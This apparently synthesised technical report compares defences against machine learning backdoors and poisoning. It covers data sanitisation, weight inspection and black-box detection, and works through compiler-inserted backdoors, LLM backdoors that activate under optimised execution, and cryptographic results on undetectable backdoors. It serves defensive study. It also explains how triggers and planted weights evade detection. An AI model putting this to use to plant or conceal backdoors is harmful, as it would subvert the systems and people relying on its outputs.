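# Comparing defences against machine learning attacks: data sanitisation, weight inspection and black-box detection across training, inference and compiler attacks

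## Training, inference and compiler attacks, and the three kinds of defence

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from data instead of rules written by a programmer. This gives attackers more ways to compromise it than they have with ordinary software. They can add bad examples to the training data, alter the file that stores the trained model, give the running system a misleading input, or corrupt the compiler, which turns the model into runnable code. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

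This report compares three classes of defence. Data sanitisation finds and removes harmful examples from the training data, before or during training. Weight inspection looks for signs of an attack in the trained model, using its parameters, internal activations or gradients. Black-box detection uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A defence cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace in what it examines.

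Many attacks in this literature are backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only under a condition the attacker chooses. The input pattern or operating condition that activates a backdoor is its trigger. Gu and colleagues published an early example in 2017, a classifier that labelled road signs normally but returned "speed limit" for a stop sign with a small added pattern (Guo, Tondi and Barni, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021).

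### From collected photographs to a running classifier

A road-sign classifier is also a convenient example to follow through every stage of production. The steps here follow the order of the pipeline map in *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which shows where an attacker could act (insertion points) and what a defender could examine (observation points).

Engineers begin with photographs and labels. They throw out useless, odd or badly labelled pictures and divide the rest into a training set and a test set. Preprocessing may rotate the pictures or shift their colours, and a sampler then groups the training pictures into batches. Up to this point, everything is data that a person can open and look at.

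Designers choose an architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers and the connections between them, and write it in a framework such as PyTorch. The architecture contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from initial weights, repeatedly runs batches of data through the network, measures the error with a loss function and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The result is a model file. Engineers often shrink this file by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

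A framework can run a model one operation at a time, which is called eager execution. This is slow, so many deployments use a deep learning compiler, software that translates a trained model into faster code for particular hardware. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the compiler's front end turns the model into a graph of operations and simplifies it, for example by fusing two operations into one, and how the back end generates code for the chosen processor. Between these stages, the model exists in one or more intermediate representations, which are lower-level than the framework's code but higher-level than machine code. The compiler's output may be a single binary file or a graph that a separate program, the runtime, interprets. The compiled model then runs on an operating system and a chip. An image classifier, for example, takes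 a photograph, computes a score for each class, and gives the class with the highest score as its answer.

Compilation ought to change the speed and nothing else, and it nearly manages this. Chen and colleagues give a two-operation example in which the original model computes

(0.1 × x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0

and the compiled version computes 0.1 × x + 0.2. On paper these are equal. In a computer each intermediate result gets rounded, so the order of the operations affects the last digits. Write M(x) for the original model's scores on input x and C(x) for the compiled model's. Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards:

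- semantic equivalence: C(x) = M(x) for every possible input;
- decision equivalence: the highest-scoring class is the same for every possible input, though the scores may differ;
- observable decision equivalence: the highest-scoring class is the same for every input in a finite sample.

Tests of three compilers covered three image classifiers on a CPU and a GPU, with 100 images in each setting. The scores differed in every setting, though by less than a millionth, and the labels always agreed. The compilers therefore met the observable standard in these tests but not the semantic one. Nobody can test decision equivalence on every input, and an attacker can use inputs outside the sample.

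### Where an attack enters

Training-time attacks take place before the model file is finished. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. Some poisoned examples have false labels, which an attentive curator might notice, but "clean-label" attacks keep the labels correct. An attacker may also leave the data alone and alter the training by changing the loss function, the order in which the sampler supplies batches, or a third-party library. A third option is to edit the weights after training and pass on the result. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that this bypasses any cleaning of the data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) adds a fourth, a malicious branch in the architecture itself. Retraining on clean data changes the weights but does not remove the branch.

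Inference-time attacks target a system in use. Some use adversarial inputs, which closely resemble ordinary ones but cause the model to give a wrong answer. These attacks require no earlier tampering, since they exploit mistakes that an honestly trained model already makes. Others tamper with the running system, which is closer to conventional hacking. For example, an attacker might change a few bits of the weights in memory or replace a library the program relies on. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generators through their source of random numbers. The model weights remain bit-for-bit identical to the official release, so checking the stored file would not reveal the attack.

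Backdoors are hard to classify because the inputs that trigger them also arrive at inference. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. It is sensible to classify a backdoor by the stage at which it entered and to treat the trigger as its activation.

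Compiler-stage attacks come in two forms, which differ in what the attacker controls. In the older form, the compiler is malicious. Ken Thompson described the idea for ordinary programs in 1984, and Clifford and colleagues applied it to machine learning. They consider three routes: a user downloads a model that somebody else has compiled; a user installs a compiler, or rents a compilation service, without auditing it; or an attacker contributes a new back end or optimisation step to a reputable compiler project. In all three cases, the training data and weights can be clean.

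In the newer form, the attacker changes only the model and relies on the tiny rounding differences described above. Chen and colleagues crafted models that behaved normally when run as written but acquired a working backdoor when an official, unmodified compiler processed them. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the threat to large language models. Its backdoor activates only when the input contains a trigger and the model runs under optimised execution; otherwise the model gives its normal output. Teams commonly download a model, check it under eager execution, and then serve the same weights through an optimised backend, where the model can behave differently from how it did in the check.

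### What a defender must hold

The three classes of defence differ most usefully in what they require a defender to possess.

Data sanitisation requires access to the training examples. A laboratory that trains its own classifier has them, but a company that outsourced the training or downloaded a finished model usually does not, so it cannot use this defence. Weight inspection requires the model file in readable form, and many methods also need a small set of examples known to be clean for comparison. Black-box detection requires only the ability to send inputs and read answers, so it is often the only option for customers of an online service. A defender who has the model file can also use it.

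Query access is weaker than access to the model file, but against a compiler-stage attack it may be what lets a defender test the program that was altered. Weight inspection normally examines the stored model, whereas queries can go to the compiled program that serves users.

Some methods could fit more than one class. One way to clean a training set is to train a model on it and look for examples that produce unusual internal activations. That counts as data sanitisation here because it flags training examples. Reconstructing a likely trigger is weight inspection if the method uses the model's gradients, and black-box detection if it uses only queries. A filter on incoming photographs likewise belongs to the class that matches the access it needs.

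Other protections fall outside the three kinds of defence, such as auditing a compiler's source code, reading the compiled binary, or comparing a file with a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version. These depend on provenance, a verifiable record of where data, weights, code and compiled files came from and how they were made. File scanners also fall outside the three kinds. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that safe file formats and scanners address code that runs when a model loads, not behaviour stored in the weights. A clean scan therefore rules out one kind of malicious file but does not show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

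### Detecting, removing and blocking

Detecting an attack means deciding, yes or no, whether a photograph is poisoned, a model has a backdoor or a query contains a trigger, for example. Removing an attack means producing a cleaned dataset or model. Blocking an attack means stopping its harmful effect, which a defender can sometimes do without removing the attack.

In practice, a defence may detect an attack or disable it without doing both. Guo and colleagues describe pre-emptive defences that process every input, or every suspect model, without first deciding whether anything is wrong. Such a defence may disable a backdoor without the model's owner ever learning that it existed. Conversely, a detector can correctly flag a model as compromised but offer no way to repair it, in which case the remedy is to discard the model.

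Blocking is easiest to see with attacks that waste resources. A language model normally stops by producing an end marker, and tampering with its weights can suppress that marker so the text runs on. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) observes that input checks find nothing anomalous in this case, but a limit on output length, enforced outside the model, still ends the run. A coverage table of attacks and defences would mislead readers if it used the same mark for stopping the damage and finding the cause.

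### The measures, with an example

Testers evaluate a backdoor by measuring the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of untriggered inputs it classifies correctly, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. Suppose the road-sign classifier labels 970 of 1,000 untriggered photographs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 97%. Testers then add the trigger to 400 photographs of signs outside the attacker's target class, and the model gives 380 of them the target label, so the attack success rate is 95%. They leave out the target class because its photographs should receive that label anyway. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, so good accuracy in acceptance tests is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

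A detector's true positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Guo and colleagues report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. If a training set holds 50,000 photographs, 500 of them poisoned, and a sanitisation method flags 450 poisoned photographs and 990 clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% (450 of 500) and its false positive rate is 2% (990 of 49,500).

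Two problems remain despite those good figures. Only 450 of the 1,440 flagged photographs, or 31%, are poisoned, because clean photographs are so much more numerous. The 48,560 photographs that are kept still include 50 poisoned ones, about one in a thousand. Guo and colleagues report an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with a smaller share of poisoned data, so removing nine-tenths of the poisoned photographs might not reduce the attack success rate by nine-tenths, or at all. The only way to know is to retrain on the remaining photographs and measure the rate again.

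The same false positive rate can also produce very different numbers of errors, because the defences check different items. Data sanitisation usually checks individual training examples, weight inspection checks whole models, and a filter on incoming photographs checks single queries. At a 2% false positive rate, weight inspection would wrongly reject 20 models in a catalogue of 1,000 clean ones, while the filter would raise 20,000 false alarms in a service that handles a million harmless queries a day.

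All these rates also depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A true positive rate measured only against attackers who don't try to evade the defence is probably optimistic for anyone facing a determined attacker. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers.

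### How published classifications draw the lines

Anyone who reads further will meet the same methods under other names. Abad and colleagues sort defences by timing (pre-training, in-training, post-training) and separately by domain: input space for the samples that go into the model, feature space for its internal activations, parameter space for its weights. Guo and colleagues use three levels, with a trap in the wording: their "data level" means inputs at test time, and defences that examine training data belong to their "training dataset level". Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, split the life of an image classifier into five stages. The terms correspond roughly like this:

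| Term used here | Abad and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sanitisation | Pre-training, sometimes in-training | Training dataset level | Pre-training, sometimes training |
| Weight inspection | Post-training; feature or parameter space | Model level, white-box | Post-training |
| Black-box detection | Post-training; often input space | Data level or model level, black-box | Inference; post-training for tests of a whole model |

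The categories match only loosely because the timing of a defence doesn't determine the defender's access. A "post-training" defender may be able to read every weight or only send queries, and the chances of success are very different in the two cases.

Classifications of attacks also differ. The NIST taxonomy has two stages, training and deployment. Wu and colleagues place tampering with the weights on a device under deployment and adversarial inputs under inference; both count as inference-time attacks in this report. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) count eight stages for language-model systems in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. They warn that "poisoning" alone is too vague, since what is poisoned may be pretraining data, a document store, a tool description or a monitoring log.

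Attack classifications mostly leave out compilation. Wu and colleagues do not treat it as a separate stage, and the NIST index of attack types has no entry for it, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model can appear benign at full precision and turn harmful after quantisation. Childress and colleagues include malicious compilers as one source of architectural backdoors. The honest-compiler attack is the hardest to classify, because the attacker finishes before compilation starts. This report counts both that attack and backdoors activated by quantisation as compiler-stage attacks, because the harmful behaviour does not exist until the model is compiled or quantised.

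## Which inspection point can see which attack: the argument from the pipeline

A defender who knows where an attack entered can often work out, without an experiment, that a particular check will miss it. Clifford and colleagues drew their pipeline map partly for this purpose. They labelled 24 insertion points A to X and 24 observation points 1 to 24, then sorted published attacks into a table with a row for each of ten families and a column for each observation point. One row is their own attack, ImpNet, a backdoor that a malicious compiler adds to a model's graph of operations. The paper came out as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2024.

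The numbers follow the order of the pipeline. Numbers 1 to 7 are for states of the data, 8 and 9 for the model's design and code, 10 to 13 for the compiler's source code and intermediate representations, 14 to 17 for the weights and training settings, 18 to 22 for the hardware and software that run the model, 23 for the model's inputs, and 24 for the whole model seen only from outside.

The table's legend has six entries:

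- the backdoor is not present;
- it is detectable;
- it is detectable in theory, but difficult to detect in practice;
- it is present but not detectable;
- it is present, and detectable at a later stage but not directly here;
- not applicable.

A yes-or-no table would record both "not present" and "present but not detectable" as "no", although they call for different responses. A better detector might find a trace that current methods miss, but if there is no trace, it can't help and the defender has to examine something else. "Detectable at a later stage" suits models like those Chen and colleagues made for honest compilers, where a test that reveals nothing before compilation might work afterwards.

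### The rule behind the table

Most of the argument follows from the rule that an inspection cannot find an attack that entered after the inspected object was made, or one that sits in a different object. In a 2024 poster, Clifford and colleagues write that most existing defences fail against ImpNet because "they examine the model in places it doesn't exist".

The rule can be put more exactly. Draw the pipeline as a set of arrows, each running from a step to whatever that step affects. An attack at insertion point i can change an object o only if some chain of arrows leads from i to o. If there is no such chain, o is the same with or without the attack. (Where training involves chance, the probabilities of the possible results are the same.) Any test T must then flag o equally often in both cases:

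P(T flags o | attack) = P(T flags o | no attack)

The true positive rate of the test T equals its false positive rate. If T wrongly flags 2% of clean models, it will also flag 2% of attacked ones, which is no better than rejecting one model in fifty at random. Improving T doesn't help, because its input contains no information about whether the attack took place.

"After" here refers to the order of production rather than the date. Someone could inspect the stored weights a year after compilation and still find no sign of what the compiler added, because the compiler wrote its output to a different file.

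For the ten families in the table, the rule gives the earliest object in which a defender could hope to find a trace:

| Attack family | Insertion point | Earliest object that could show a trace |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets and similar data poisoning | A (original data) | Collected data |
| Quantisation backdoors | A and O (original data, training) | Collected data |
| Reordered training data | F (sampling) | Sampled batches |
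| Architectural backdoors | G (model design) | Model design or code |
| TrojanNet, which adds a separate trigger-detecting network | G and P (model design, trained weights) | Model design or code |
| ImpNet | I (compiler's graph optimisation) | Compiler's intermediate representations |
| Direct weight manipulation | P (trained weights) | Trained weights |
| DeepPayload, which alters a compiled program | V (machine code) | Machine code |
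| Subnet replacement, which alters weights at runtime | W (operating system) | Running system |
| Adversarial examples | X (inputs) | Live inputs |

Fifteen of the 24 lettered insertion points have no row. This reflects which attacks Clifford and colleagues chose to classify and isn't evidence that those points are safe. For instance, Childress and colleagues describe malicious export tools and compromised accelerator chips, which would belong at H and S.

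### Following five attacks through the pipeline

Poisoned data leaves traces at more stages than the other attacks do. The altered photographs pass through the data stages, training on them changes the weights, and the weights shape the compiled program and its answers. The rule therefore excludes none of the three classes of defence, but it matters which state of the data a defender checks. If an attacker adds the poison during preprocessing (E), the original photographs are clean, and a curator who approved them made no mistake. The defender would have to check the preprocessed data or the batches to find the poison.

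*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes control of the data from control of the sampling, which includes reordering the training batches. An attacker who reorders batches leaves every photograph and label unchanged, so data sanitisation has no harmful example to remove. The only evidence in the data is the order of the batches at point 7, which a defender would have to check. The reordering does affect the weights, so under the rule weight inspection and black-box detection remain possible. The attack seems less dependable than ordinary poisoning. Clifford and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 45.1%, with a range from 16.2% to 91.0%, against 92.7% for BadNets, but they caution that the original studies used different models, datasets and triggers.

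Edited weights bypass data sanitisation, and whether weight inspection can help depends on which copy the attacker edited. Direct manipulation changes the trained weights, so the evidence is in the stored file. Subnet replacement uses control of the operating system to change the parameters while the model is running, and DeepPayload changes the compiled program. In both cases, the original model file can remain unchanged.

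ImpNet, which a malicious compiler inserts, leaves even less for the usual checks to find because it is absent from the data, the architecture and the weights. It is present in the machine code, but Clifford and colleagues consider finding it there intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the precise attack. A compiler that produces a graph for a runtime to interpret leaves the added branch in a fairly readable structure. Clifford and colleagues chose instead to compile the whole model to machine code, which hides more because the original graph is much harder to reconstruct.

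This also clears up an apparent contradiction in the survey by Childress and colleagues. They say that static graph inspection misses compiler-time insertions, but also describe a graph comparison that exposes them. Both can be true, because inspecting the exported model before compilation finds nothing, whereas comparing it with the compiled graph can reveal the extra branch.

Defenders can also inspect the compiler's source code. It exists before the compiled model does, but it may already contain the instructions that insert the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues say that careful reading of the source could stop ImpNet, but only if the attacker contributed code to a compiler project.

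The rule leads to a different conclusion for the honest-compiler attack by Chen and colleagues. The stored weights in that attack differ from those of a clean model, so weight inspection could in principle detect it, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Adversarial inputs enter the pipeline last, at inference, so an earlier check of the training data, weights or program cannot reveal them. Such a check may show that the model is easy to fool, but not whether anyone will attack it. To catch the attack, a defender has to examine live inputs or the model's responses to them.

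Data sanitisation therefore cannot detect anything that enters after the training batches are made, and weight inspection misses anything that enters after the inspected file is made. Black-box detection can cover more attacks, since nearly every attack in the table ends up affecting the behaviour of the running model. The rule does not exclude it as long as the queries go to the program actually in use, but a backdoor may change the answers only for inputs the defender never tries.

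### Why outside tests may still miss a compiler backdoor

Clifford and colleagues therefore argue separately that ImpNet is undetectable from outside, based on the size of the search. The infected model gives exactly the same answers as the clean one on ordinary inputs, so a defender who sends queries can detect the attack only by hitting on the trigger. The difficulty depends on the number of possible triggers, which they measure as entropy. For a defender who already knows the trigger's general form, a trigger with E bits of entropy is one of 2^E equally likely possibilities.

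Clifford and colleagues' image trigger has 300 bits, or about 2 × 10^90 possibilities, which is too many to search. Their text trigger has just over 22 bits, or about 4.8 million possibilities. They describe this as enough against a casual defender, but a program sending 1,000 queries a second could try them all in about 80 minutes. The text trigger is therefore undetectable only to someone who doesn't know what kind of trigger to look for or can't send that many queries.

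### The verdicts on existing defences

Clifford and colleagues also judged whole families of defence against ImpNet. They decompiled one infected model, but otherwise reached their verdicts by reasoning rather than by testing the defences. Some of these verdicts are much more reliable than others.

Model reconstruction is meant to repair a backdoored model by changing its weights, but ImpNet doesn't alter the weights. Training-sample filtering removes suspicious examples, and poison suppression is meant to stop a backdoor from forming during training. Neither can affect ImpNet, which is inserted after training. Certified defences add random noise to the training data, and sometimes to deployed inputs, to guarantee resistance to small changes in the input. The training noise has no effect on ImpNet for the same reason.

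Trigger synthesis tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model, and model diagnosis judges whether a whole model is infected. The rule excludes versions of either that examine the stored weights or architecture. The argument against versions that only send queries depends on how many possible triggers they would have to search, and it is much stronger for the image trigger than for the text trigger.

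In metamorphic testing, a tester looks for compiler errors by changing a model in ways that should not affect its behaviour, compiling the versions, and checking that their outputs agree. Clifford and colleagues expect an infected compiler to pass, because the backdoor changes nothing in any version on inputs without the trigger. This seems right, as long as no test input happens to contain the trigger.

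Clifford and colleagues' verdicts on defences that act on live inputs are less well supported. Preprocessing changes each input before it reaches the model, to try to destroy any trigger. If the change is predictable, an attacker can allow for it. If it is random or discards information, as with added noise or JPEG compression, Clifford and colleagues concede that it could disable the ImpNet they built. They expect a sturdier trigger would survive, but left that for future research. The same applies to the part of certified defences that runs at deployment.

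The ImpNet paper also considers filters on incoming inputs. Many of these filters assume that triggers are statistical outliers or that the backdoor is in the weights, and both assumptions are false for ImpNet. The paper suggests a related defence that might work, which is to run the model on the original input and again on a slightly noisy copy. Completely different answers would suggest a backdoor. The runs must be kept wholly separate, since a compiler that optimised them together could insert a backdoor into the combination, and the check doubles either the running time or the hardware needed. The paper predicts that a noise-resistant trigger would defeat this check too. Another proposal monitors the outputs of individual layers for anything unusual, but the paper argues that an attacker could disguise those outputs.

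All of these are predictions about attacks that Clifford and colleagues had not built. They may be correct, but predicting that an improved attack would probably evade a defence is a weaker finding than showing that the defence examines a file the attack does not modify. A coverage table that recorded both as failures would hide this difference.

A cryptographic signature shows that a file came from someone who holds a particular key. If that person's compiler is infected, the signature will still be valid on an infected program. Clifford and colleagues also looked at compiling each layer separately, so that the compiler never has both the model's input and its output. This might stop ImpNet, but a backdoor could pass its signal from one layer to the next, and using a different compiler for each layer would give attackers more compilers to target. Automated code scanners don't help much with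 the compiler's source either, because they look for faults such as memory errors, and the malicious code is valid code that does something the owner didn't want.

### How far the argument goes

Clifford and colleagues therefore conclude that defenders need provenance for the whole pipeline. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, lists what this covers: the model, the tools that compile it, the training data and even the order of the batches. Schneier (2022), in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, attributes that summary to Ross Anderson, one of Clifford's co-authors. For supply-chain backdoors, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* similarly recommends provenance controls, parameter audits and integrity checks in addition to clean data.

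The pipeline argument strongly supports the negative half of this conclusion, that no single early inspection can show that later stages are safe. It doesn't follow that provenance would be enough. A complete and accurate record may show that reviewers approved a malicious contribution before it entered the compiler. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that even formally proving the compiler's optimisations, and proving that the binary resulted from them, might not be completely sufficient.

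Where the argument does establish a blind spot, every method that examines the same object shares it, including methods not yet invented. An experiment tests only particular detectors against particular attacks, but it can check whether the reasoning holds in practice. In one experiment that fits the argument well, reported by Childress and colleagues, Langford and colleagues reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. An architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2%, while a BadNets backdoor, which is stored in the weights, fell below 2%. Compiler-time insertions have had less of this kind of checking, and Childress and colleagues wrote in 2025 that benchmarks had left them largely untested.

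The conclusions also depend on how complete the map is, and Clifford and colleagues note that theirs leaves out the compilation that takes place for training. If a malicious compiler is also used for training, it can alter the weights as they form, leaving a change that weight inspection could find. A compiler can also insert an ordinary weight-based backdoor instead of an added branch. The backdoor would then be in the compiled program's copy of the weights but not in the original model file.

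The argument cannot show that a defence works where the attack is visible. The rule excludes very little for poisoned data, which passes through many observation points, and it gives no detection rate for any of them. A defender who inspects the right object can still miss the attack. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, which Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious sub-graph added to a model. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated weight edits that are computationally infeasible to detect, even for a defender who holds the complete model.

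## Proved limits on detecting backdoors

The pipeline argument covers attacks that leave the inspected object unchanged. Cryptographers have proved a stronger limit for certain neural networks, where an attacker can alter the weights and a defender can't detect the change even by reading all of them. But each theorem applies to a particular construction and relies on the unproven assumption that some computational problem is hard.

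### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sets out the definitions that later work has built on. In its main example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. An honest firm runs an agreed training algorithm, while a dishonest one runs a modified version that returns a secret key along with the classifier. Anyone with the key can reverse the decision on a loan application by changing a few minor details.

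Suppose the bank runs a test T on the classifier it receives. The test's advantage is

| P(T flags a dishonest firm's model) − P(T flags an honest firm's model) |

which is the gap between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The theorems limit how large this gap can be when the attack does change the inspected object.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that can only query a model do almost no better than guessing whether it has the backdoor. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for tests that also have access to the architecture and every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, since a defender who has the weights can also run queries.

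Computational undetectability limits only tests that run in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem). Every such test has a negligible advantage, but a test that ran for billions of years might succeed. Statistical undetectability limits every test, however long it runs. Its usual measure is the total variation distance between honest and dishonest models, which equals the largest advantage any test could have. If that distance is 0.01 and a test wrongly flags 2% of clean models, the test can flag at most 3% of backdoored ones.

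### Networks with provably hidden backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about queries applies to any classifier and requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The dishonest firm adds code to the classifier that checks each input for a digital signature and overrides the usual output if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without it has almost no chance of activating the backdoor. The large number of possible triggers protected ImpNet's image backdoor similarly, but a signature gives more protection because even a defender who has read the checking code would find it hard to forge.

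A defender who can inspect the weights might well notice the checking code, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide. The theorem therefore rules out reliable detection by queries but not by weight inspection.

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem covers a much narrower class, networks with one hidden layer that use random Fourier features. Such a network draws its first-layer weights at random, applies a cosine to each unit and trains only the output layer. The dishonest firm runs the agreed algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, replacing them with others that no efficient test can distinguish from genuine ones. Anyone with the backdoor key can then reverse the network's decision on any input by changing a small number of the input's components. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of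 points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type, under a different hardness assumption.

All three classes of defence fail against this attack because the training data are clean and no efficient test can detect the backdoor from the weights or the answers to queries. Even a client who obtained proof that the firm ran the right algorithm on the right data could receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, so provenance would have to cover randomness as well as data and code.

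It is less clear how useful this backdoor is to an attacker. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided that every firm, honest or not, obfuscates its model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. The method converts the network to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back. The theorem assumes one-way functions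 and indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that makes the obfuscated versions of any two programs of the same size and behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. The attacker can obtain any chosen label by changing an input slightly, and outsiders who see these altered inputs can't make new ones.

This condition seriously restricts the theorem, which compares an obfuscated clean model with an obfuscated backdoored one and so does not protect an attacker whose customers refuse obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues call these constructions far from practical because the obfuscation is so inefficient. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues must also assume a method for hiding messages in text, since text has no equivalent of a tiny change to a number.

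Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem is the statistical one. It covers deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n;
- the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a bounded range, as pixel values are.

The attacker chooses the random matrix together with a secret pattern that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding the pattern to any input produces a quite different input with nearly the same output. This gives the attacker less control than choosing a label would, but it could produce false matches in a system that compares images by their outputs. The backdoor is undetectable without any hardness assumption; the proof assumes that lattice problems are hard only to show that outsiders can't find such pairs of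 inputs themselves.

The undetectability isn't perfect, however. The total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or around 0.01 when n is 10,000 times m. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a quick test that comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, which tend to be very slightly smaller in a backdoored model. Their demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, used a first layer with m = 256 and n = 784. This makes √(m/n) 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little, and the paper leaves the exact distance for future work.

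In a separate test on single-layer networks, the planted patterns cancelled out hundreds of millions of times better than any that three search algorithms found. A standard statistical test detected nothing unusual in the weights. But Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors this strong. They think efficient tests would still fail to detect them, but have not proved it.

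### Planted patterns and natural features

These attackers control the weights or the random numbers and do not poison training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably not achieve white-box undetectability. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) explains that if an attacker can teach a model which inputs count as triggers through labelled examples alone, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training. The defender needs the full model and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used.

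Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack success rate and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. This removes one possible barrier for defenders, but reconstructing a known backdoor's rule is a different task from detecting an unknown backdoor. Reconstruction also requires triggered examples, which the defender might get from an investigation after an attack.

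Poisoned data raises a difficulty unrelated to cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. A model trained on the altered dataset leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. They also found a trigger in the unmodified dataset: adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model answer "tennis ball".

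A dataset might contain pictures of cats in hats because an attacker added the hats or because people happened to photograph cats wearing them. If the files are identical in both cases, any test on them gives the same answer. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting poisoned examples is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this argument with demonstrations but do not estimate how often detectors fail. The argument applies to a defender who has only the dataset, and records of who supplied each picture might distinguish the two cases.

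Every method that looks for poisoned data must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues list the usual assumptions along with ways they fail:

- Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a model's internal activations. An attacker who knows about the defence can make them overlap.
- The trigger is small or has a particular shape. A hat need not be either.
- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data. Some clean-label attacks violate this.
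- The natural features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Many useful features are rare.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If g(k) is the average output after training with k such examples, the strength is g(k + 1) − g(k). If a planted pattern isn't the strongest feature, some natural feature is a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. The assumption is sensible when an attack has taken place, but on a clean dataset the strongest feature is a natural one, and the method would presumably flag it.

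### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A bank that examines a loan classifier before using it has no suspicious application to work from. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who does, and who also has the full model. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a class of typical inputs and an original function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
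2. A random draw from the typical inputs picks the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives the wrong label on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of typical inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which.

The trigger must be drawn at random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an f that already behaved oddly on that input and "insert" the backdoor by removing the oddity. The defender would then have no way to tell the two functions apart.

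For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension d of the family of functions that both sides draw from. This is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains every possible combination of labels, so it measures how flexible the family is. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The strategy is to label small random samples with the suspect model, train a fresh model on each and let the fresh models vote on the suspicious input. Small samples seldom include the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the fresh models mostly learn the original behaviour. If the vote disagrees with the suspect model, the defender flags the input.

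The constants in the proof give a success rate of at least about 1 − 15dε. With a VC dimension d of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 98.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in ten thousand, the bound guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. Narrow backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the fresh models are less likely to learn them. Large networks have huge VC dimensions. Kaneko's analysis also uses VC dimension, and he notes that this makes his general bound loose for current language models.

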